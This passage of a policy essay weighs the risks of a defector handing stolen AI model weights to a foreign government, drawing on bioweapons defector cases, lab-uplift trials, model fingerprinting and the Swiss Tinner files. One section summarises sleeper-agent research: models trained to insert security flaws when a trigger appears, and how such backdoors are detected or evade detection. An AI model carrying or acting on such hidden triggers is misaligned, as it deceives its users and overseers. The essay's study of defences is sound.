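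Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so someone who stole a private model might have longer before free models caught up. If the stolen model were six months ahead of the models on sale, and free models were three months behind those, he would have about nine months. Escaping and getting the model running would use up part of that time. Alibekov had been out of his programme for about eight months when he reached the United States. If he had been carrying weights instead of memories, they would have lost most of their advantage before his debriefing began.

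But a dangerous ability is still dangerous after better models appear. If a model can help someone attack a power station in March, it can still do so in December, unless the station's owners have improved their defences. According to an October 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, an open-weight model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Installing the update would protect those users. Defences against disease usually take longer, since a government may have to develop a vaccine and persuade people to take it.

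This objection is right about the danger, but the theft still matters only until anyone can download an equally capable model. After that, the stolen copy adds almost nothing to the existing risk, and the important question is whether developers should have published the free model.

The theft would matter for longer if developers stopped publishing models with a particular dangerous ability. DeepSeek's new policy on withholding weights could have this effect. Free models might then keep catching up in general but stay years behind in biology, for example, and a stolen model that was good at biology would keep its advantage. The same is true of a model that a government trained on secret data, because outsiders might never publish an equivalent.

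### Can a model teach laboratory skill?

Papers and samples from a weapons programme do not pass on its staff's tacit knowledge. A model might do better than papers, because a beginner can ask it questions, describe what went wrong and show it photographs. Unlike a human expert, it can also advise many people at once. If that were enough to replace years of training, stolen weights could be more useful to a weapons programme than anything Vladimir Pasechnik or Alibekov could have carried.

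Models already do very well on written tests. Early in 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reported an experiment in which beginners worked on difficult biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts using only the internet had also attempted four of the sets of problems, and the beginners with AI beat them on three. The models alone often did better than the beginners who had their help, so the beginners were not using the models to their full ability.

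These results are impressive, but they concern work that people can do at a desk. The company Active Site tested whether AI also helped people in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, it gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). The scorers did not know who had used AI.

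The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. They got GPT-5 only in about the last two weeks of the study. The companies' safety filters were off, so the group's access was closer to that of someone who had the weights.

Only 4 of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) finished the three central tasks, compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8 per cent succeeding against 55.3 per cent, though the difference could plausibly be due to chance. Its members also tended to get further in tasks they did not finish. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. The models might therefore have made people somewhat less successful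 or more than doubled their chances. Both groups said that YouTube had helped them more than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a skilled person's hands do.

The trial was too small to detect a moderate benefit. Its planners had expected 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the companies that made the models, helped fund the trial, but Active Site had registered its main measure of success in advance, which makes it harder to choose a convenient result afterwards.

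In some ways the tasks were also easier than a real project. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy materials or combine the steps into one continuous process. Anyone who failed under these conditions would be even less likely to succeed alone, and even those who succeeded would still be far from having a weapon.

Lack of tacit knowledge was one obstacle, and unworkable plans were another. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reread the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for one of the central tasks. The notebooks showed that just 29 of the 60 people who requested materials had a workable plan in their final attempt, and the models had often given the others bad advice. The original analysis had suggested that 56 of the 60 had chosen correctly, and since only 12 succeeded, it had looked as if most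 failed for lack of practical skill.

So up to 12 of the 29 people who had a sound plan, or 41 per cent, succeeded. Those without one might not have done as well even with better advice, because people who recognised a good plan may also have been better at laboratory work. But the result weakens the claim that a lack of laboratory skill was the main obstacle, and it suggests that a model that gave better advice would have helped more. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

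The models in the trial are now well out of date. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model released about a year after the trial ended, on Raschka's index. The trial is good evidence about what beginners could do with AI in mid-2025, but it should not reassure anyone about a model stolen today.

Newer tests suggest that laboratory work is still harder for models than written questions. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records of 20 real experiments in drug discovery and genomics, and asked them to decide what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratories' own decisions. The agents interpreted earlier results well but rarely chose the right next experiment. When given a one-sentence hint, they often showed that they had the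 necessary knowledge. A laboratory's decision is not always the best one, so 41 per cent may understate the models' judgement. Hall writes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT also found that AI was helping researchers less in the laboratory than elsewhere.

It would be alarming if the AI group did much better in a future trial. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a fivefold benefit from AI with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. That is only a rough judgement, and before Active Site published its results, forecasters had expected 27 per cent of the AI group to finish the central tasks, about five times the actual share.

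All of this concerns beginners, but a government that received stolen weights could give them to trained scientists. Scientists would notice bad advice more easily and already have the practical skill that a model cannot demonstrate, so they might benefit more from the model than beginners would. They would also need it less, since they could do much of the work without it. Active Site's trial did not test trained scientists or compare a stolen model with one available to download.

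## What a receiving government could do with a copy of the weights

How much harm a working copy of a model can do depends on who has it. The argument's fifth premise is that the copy reaches someone more dangerous than the state that held it. A defector could give the file to a government or to a group that wants to kill large numbers of people, or upload it for anyone to download.

The argument would hold with a weaker premise. The closed state keeps its original weights after a theft, so the theft adds a holder. Even a recipient half as dangerous as the closed state would add some risk, unless it used the copy mainly to defend itself.

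### A government, a group or everyone

A defector will usually choose a government, as Pasechnik, Alibekov and Kamel did, because only a government can give him asylum and protect his family. Alibekov's hosts needed him for a year because the information was in his head. A defector who hands over weights delivers most of what he has on the first day, which leaves him little to bargain with afterwards, so he has good reason to pick a government he trusts to keep its promises.

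Whether the receiving government is more dangerous than the closed state depends on which government it is. The United States already has stronger models than any that Chinese companies have published, so a stolen Chinese model would probably teach it more about China than it would add to its own abilities. A government with no strong AI developers and hostile plans for its neighbours could gain much more ability. AI engineers may not prefer the West the way Soviet weapons experts seem to have.

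A group that wants mass casualties fits the premise best, because it would use abilities that most states would hold back, but it is also the least likely to get the weights directly. It cannot offer a defector legal protection, and he would have to share its aims, be desperate for money or not know who was paying him. If the group did get the weights, it would still need chips and skilled people. Aum Shinrikyo's failures with germ weapons suggest that money alone would not be enough.

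If a defector uploaded the weights, such a group would get the same file without recruiting anyone. He might do this because he thinks no government should have them to itself, or because he wants to hurt the one he fled. He would lose his bargaining power, because the officials considering his asylum claim could download the model too. That should discourage anyone who mainly wants personal safety, but not someone acting on principle or in anger.

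No defector in the weapons cases did anything equivalent to publishing a model's weights online. Vil Mirzayanov told the public about Novichok, and Alibek published a book about Biopreparat. These disclosures warned people about the programmes, but anyone trying to make the weapons would still have needed materials, equipment and years of practice. Alibek could also choose what to leave out of his book, whereas nobody can reliably remove one dangerous ability from a file of weights and leave the rest intact. A defector who published a model would therefore release its dangerous abilities along with everything else.

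The fifth premise is therefore unlikely to be true of a defector who goes to a Western government, but quite likely for one who uploads the weights. A receiving government can also make it true by accident if it accepts a copy and then lets someone steal it.

### Checking what he has brought

Officials could test a model directly, which they could not do with Pasechnik's memory. They would load the file on a computer with no outside connection and give the model work to do. Within a few days, this would expose a false story like the one about the North Korean researcher and his 15 gigabytes.

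The most useful comparison is between the stolen model and the best open-weight model, using the same tests. If the stolen model does no better, the government can stop worrying about who else has it. The testers should write their own questions and treat a low score with some caution, because they may be running an unfamiliar model badly.

Good test scores show what a model can do but not where it came from. A fraud could slightly retrain an open-weight model and present it as a state secret. Researchers have developed fingerprinting methods to identify related models. *TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) compared 32 open-weight models on a scale where 1 means identical fingerprints. Pairs with no documented relationship scored 0.22 on average, pairs from the same developer 0.38, and pairs retrained from the same original 0.39. Pairs trained separately on identical data scored highest,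 at 0.48.

A high score is thus good evidence that two models are connected, but it does not prove that one is a copy of the other. Wu and colleagues also tried to identify the originals of five models that developers had retrained on answers from DeepSeek's R1. The right original always ranked first or second among the candidates, but it ranked first only once (average rank 1.8).

A smuggled copy might well be quantized, which would make it harder to identify. At 8 bits a weight, a model's fingerprint scored 0.92 for similarity to the full-sized version's. At 4 bits it scored between 0.82 and 0.85, barely above the 0.81 for the most similar pair of different models. The largest model in the test had 32 billion weights, and the same margins may not hold for one with a trillion.

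Another fingerprint, described in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026), uses what happens inside a model when it refuses a request. The paper reports high accuracy in identifying 76 models derived from others. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) notes that established methods of comparing weights test a suspect model against one named source, so investigators using them need a candidate source and its weights. They can download the weights of every open model, but the weights of an American company's closed model are available only to the company. If officials suspect that the closed state stole the file from that company, the quickest way to check is to ask the company.

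A file that matches no published model may be a new model, or the models related to it may never have been published. If the file resembled a Chinese company's earlier releases, that would be stronger evidence for a defector's claim that he worked there. He can also explain how the company trained the model, and his questioners can check his answers against the file.

### Hidden behaviour

Even a genuine model may contain a backdoor that the defector does not know about. Its developer could have trained it to behave normally until a particular cue, or trigger, appears in a question. A closed state might send a false defector with such a model, though that would mean giving away a working model. The state might also have built the backdoor for its own purposes before anyone thought of stealing the file.

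Hubinger and colleagues showed in the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiment that backdoors of this kind can be hard to remove. According to *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), they trained models to be helpful during evaluation and harmful when the context changed. One model wrote sound code when told that the year was 2023, but inserted security flaws when told that it was 2024. The behaviour survived the safety training that developers normally use to correct a model. Because the researchers planted it deliberately, the experiment is evidence of what a hostile developer could do, not of how often this happens.

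Detection has improved since then. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) reported 92.5 per cent accuracy for a system that compares a model's answers with safe ones and asks questions with known answers. It raised no false alarms, so all its errors were missed backdoors. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models. In September, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) described a test on a rebuilt sleeper agent whose trigger was the word "deployment" in capitals. The method did not set off the behaviour, but it produced similar phrases, such as "deploy", that an investigator could use to search for the trigger.

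These methods involve running the suspect model, but Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to find the trigger from the weights alone. He trained small models to answer questions about capital cities correctly, but to agree with the user's wrong guess if the question began with a secret phrase. When the phrase was "Quartz ledger", the method picked out "ledger" from 49,152 possible pieces of text. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test.

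A receiving government could seldom use Khilar's method on a defector's file. The method requires the original model that the suspect one was trained from, and a few harmless versions for comparison. If the model came from a closed state and was never published, foreign governments may have none of these. Khilar makes no claim about models with much more than a billion weights, and he found that an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. He also cites an earlier method that separated clean from doctored models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did only a little better than guessing at 7 billion.

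Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) proved in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that a trainer can plant statistically undetectable backdoors in a large class of networks, and that having all the weights does not make them detectable. Their proof assumes that the trainer constructs the weights for that purpose. According to Khilar's summary, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that the result does not extend to backdoors that a developer plants by training on doctored examples. Training can instil only learnable triggers, so someone with the weights can reconstruct them. If that is right, the common kind of backdoor is detectable in principle, but investigators may still lack a method that works on a very large model.

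Bayes' rule can be used to estimate how much a clean scan should reassure a government. The best scanner that Khilar cites found 36 of 41 sleeper agents, with no false alarms. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30 per cent chance (an invented figure) that its file has a backdoor. If the scanner works equally well on that file and finds nothing, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. If the scanner would catch only half of such backdoors, a clean scan lowers the chance to about 18 per cent. The lower detection rate is the safer assumption for a huge model from a state whose engineers read the same papers.

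The government would do better to limit what the model can affect than to rely on finding every backdoor trigger. On an isolated computer, a backdoor can do little except mislead the people who read the model's answers.

### Study, use, share, warn or destroy

Studying the model in isolation would give a government most of the benefit for the least risk. Officials could learn how far the closed state had got and what kinds of attack the model might help with. They could also use it to find flaws in their own software, then fix them. The main objection is that someone could steal the file from the government too, so it would need the same precautions that RAND recommends to companies. Free models would probably catch up within a year, so the study need not last long.

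Using the model for ordinary government work is harder to justify, because it would have to be connected to other systems and used by many more people, and both would make a backdoor more dangerous. A government that can already buy a better model has almost no reason to accept that risk. A government that can't, or that wants a specialised ability nobody sells, would be more tempted, and might reasonably decide that a model it controls is safer than one a foreign company can switch off.

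Britain told the Americans about Pasechnik very early, and a government with stolen weights would also be tempted to share them with allies, who could check its findings and warn their own companies. But unlike a report about a defector, a copy of the weights would give an ally the model itself, and the first government could not control what happened to it after that. The government could instead share its test results and let allied scientists work with the model on the government's own guarded computers. Allies might resent this, but they could verify the results without having their own copy.

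If the closed state had stolen the weights from a foreign company, the receiving government should normally warn that company. The company could confirm that the file was its own and look for the leak before another model was stolen the same way. But the warning could endanger the defector and anyone still helping him, because a sudden search for a spy may alert the state that employs the spy. Officials could reasonably delay the warning for some weeks while they get people to safety. The case for warning is weaker if the company is from a rival country, which might use the news for its own ends.

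Destroying the copy removes one target for thieves, but it also destroys evidence. It does not affect the closed state's original or any other copy the defector made. Swiss ministers faced these problems when police seized computer files that included plans for a nuclear weapon.

### The Tinner files

Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco were Swiss engineers who worked for A. Q. Khan's smuggling network, which supplied Libya with centrifuge technology. According to Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of files from them, much of it encrypted. The files included weapon designs that were smaller and more advanced than the one Khan had sold to Libya.

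The Swiss had no nuclear weapons experts, so they asked the IAEA for help in 2006. The IAEA suggested contacting the United States or another recognised nuclear power. A senior IAEA official told Pakistan's government about the designs, and its officials were upset because they realised the designs must be Pakistan's. Pakistan publicly denied that any foreigner had access to its designs. A company that learned its weights had been stolen might react the same way.

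According to the Bundesstrafgericht (2012), Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court, the United States pressed the Swiss to hand over the data or destroy the sensitive information. Swissinfo reported that Christoph Blocher, then justice minister, later told documentary makers he had refused to hand over thousands of files. On 14 November 2007 the cabinet ordered the destruction of everything investigators had seized from the family, including material unrelated to weapons design. The Swiss federal police destroyed it under IAEA supervision.

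President Pascal Couchepin announced the destruction in May 2008, though the court dates the last of it to 6 June. He said that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow Switzerland to keep the papers, given the risk that they would reach terrorists or an unauthorised state (Swissinfo, *Government confirms nuclear papers destroyed*). A diplomat told Crail that if the Swiss could protect billions in numbered accounts, "they can guard a few CDs" (*Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*). The diplomat suspected that the real purpose was to hide the Tinners' work for Western intelligence. In August 2007, the cabinet had blocked an investigation into that work.

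Parliament's oversight delegation called the destruction disproportionate in *Fall Tinner* (2009). The justice ministry had known about the bomb plans for sixteen months before the cabinet considered how dangerous they were, and the cabinet faced no specific threat when it made its decision. Officials could have improved security and separated the plans from the rest of the material. The Americans had also suggested giving the plans to a recognised nuclear power, which would have let Swiss prosecutors consult them. The cabinet never discussed this offer.

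The destruction missed some copies even in Switzerland. In December 2008 a prosecutor found a forgotten set in his office's archive. Police had copied their final report and 39 folders of attachments in 2006, and the copies had ended up there because space was short. Other copies had gone to the courts with appeals. The *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010) of the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen der eidgenössischen Räte, the oversight committees' annual report, blames the officials in charge for not tracing where the files had been copied and kept.

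The Swiss cabinet now wanted the IAEA to take the most sensitive papers, but the IAEA refused. In June 2009 it advised that a country without nuclear weapons should not in principle hold such documents, but that it mattered why Switzerland had them. It recommended strictly limiting access during the criminal case and said that destroying the papers afterwards would be safest. Two weeks later, the cabinet decided to destroy 103 pages of weapons plans immediately. The court objected, and so did the delegation, which thought a sovereign state should be able to keep so few pages safe.

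In the end the cabinet waited until after the Tinners accepted a plea bargain in 2012. Officials destroyed the remaining copies under IAEA supervision the following year. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports 58 weapons pages. The IAEA kept a few papers on uranium enrichment at its own request.

Nobody could rule out other copies of the designs. A senior IAEA official told Albright that others must have received them, and asked how the authorities could recover them without knowing who had them. Crail writes that investigators had reportedly found the same design on computers in Bangkok and several other cities. Libya's blueprints were easier to deal with because the IAEA could seal them and send them to Washington, though Khan had presumably kept his own set. The IAEA warned in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), a report on Libya, that much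 of the network's information was electronic, "enabling easier use and dissemination".

The IAEA's 2009 advice would suit stolen weights well. A government could keep one closely guarded copy for a stated purpose and destroy it when that purpose was met. The Swiss lost track of their copies within three years, so a government should record every copy from the first day. Keeping weights for a while is also less risky than keeping bomb plans, which stay useful for decades. But no treaty like the Non-Proliferation Treaty covers model weights, and no agency like the IAEA could confirm to other countries that a government had destroyed its copy.

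### What the losing state can do

After Pasechnik defected, Soviet officials cleaned their institutes before foreigners could see them. After Kamel left, Iraq disclosed some of its secrets before he could. A state that has lost a model can also hide evidence and disclose secrets first, but these steps would help it less than they helped the Soviet Union and Iraq.

A state that cleaned its laboratory might remove evidence that it had stolen the weights or trained the model for attack, but foreign scientists could still test the copy abroad for as long as they liked. The state could still deny that the model was its own. If it has published related models, fingerprinting might make the denial less believable.

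The state could disclose first by publishing the weights itself. This would immediately end the recipient's advantage over everyone else, and might look generous in a country whose companies often publish their models. But it would give the model to every group that could not have obtained it from the defector. If the model were dangerous enough for its loss to matter, publishing it would usually make things worse.

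A state that knows which file was taken still has the original, whereas Saddam Hussein's government did not know what Kamel would say. The state can test what the model could do against its own networks and repair the weak points before the recipient finds them. It can also replace any passwords or plans that the model might have retained from secret training data. It could persuade the receiving government to return the drive, but it could not know whether other copies had been made.
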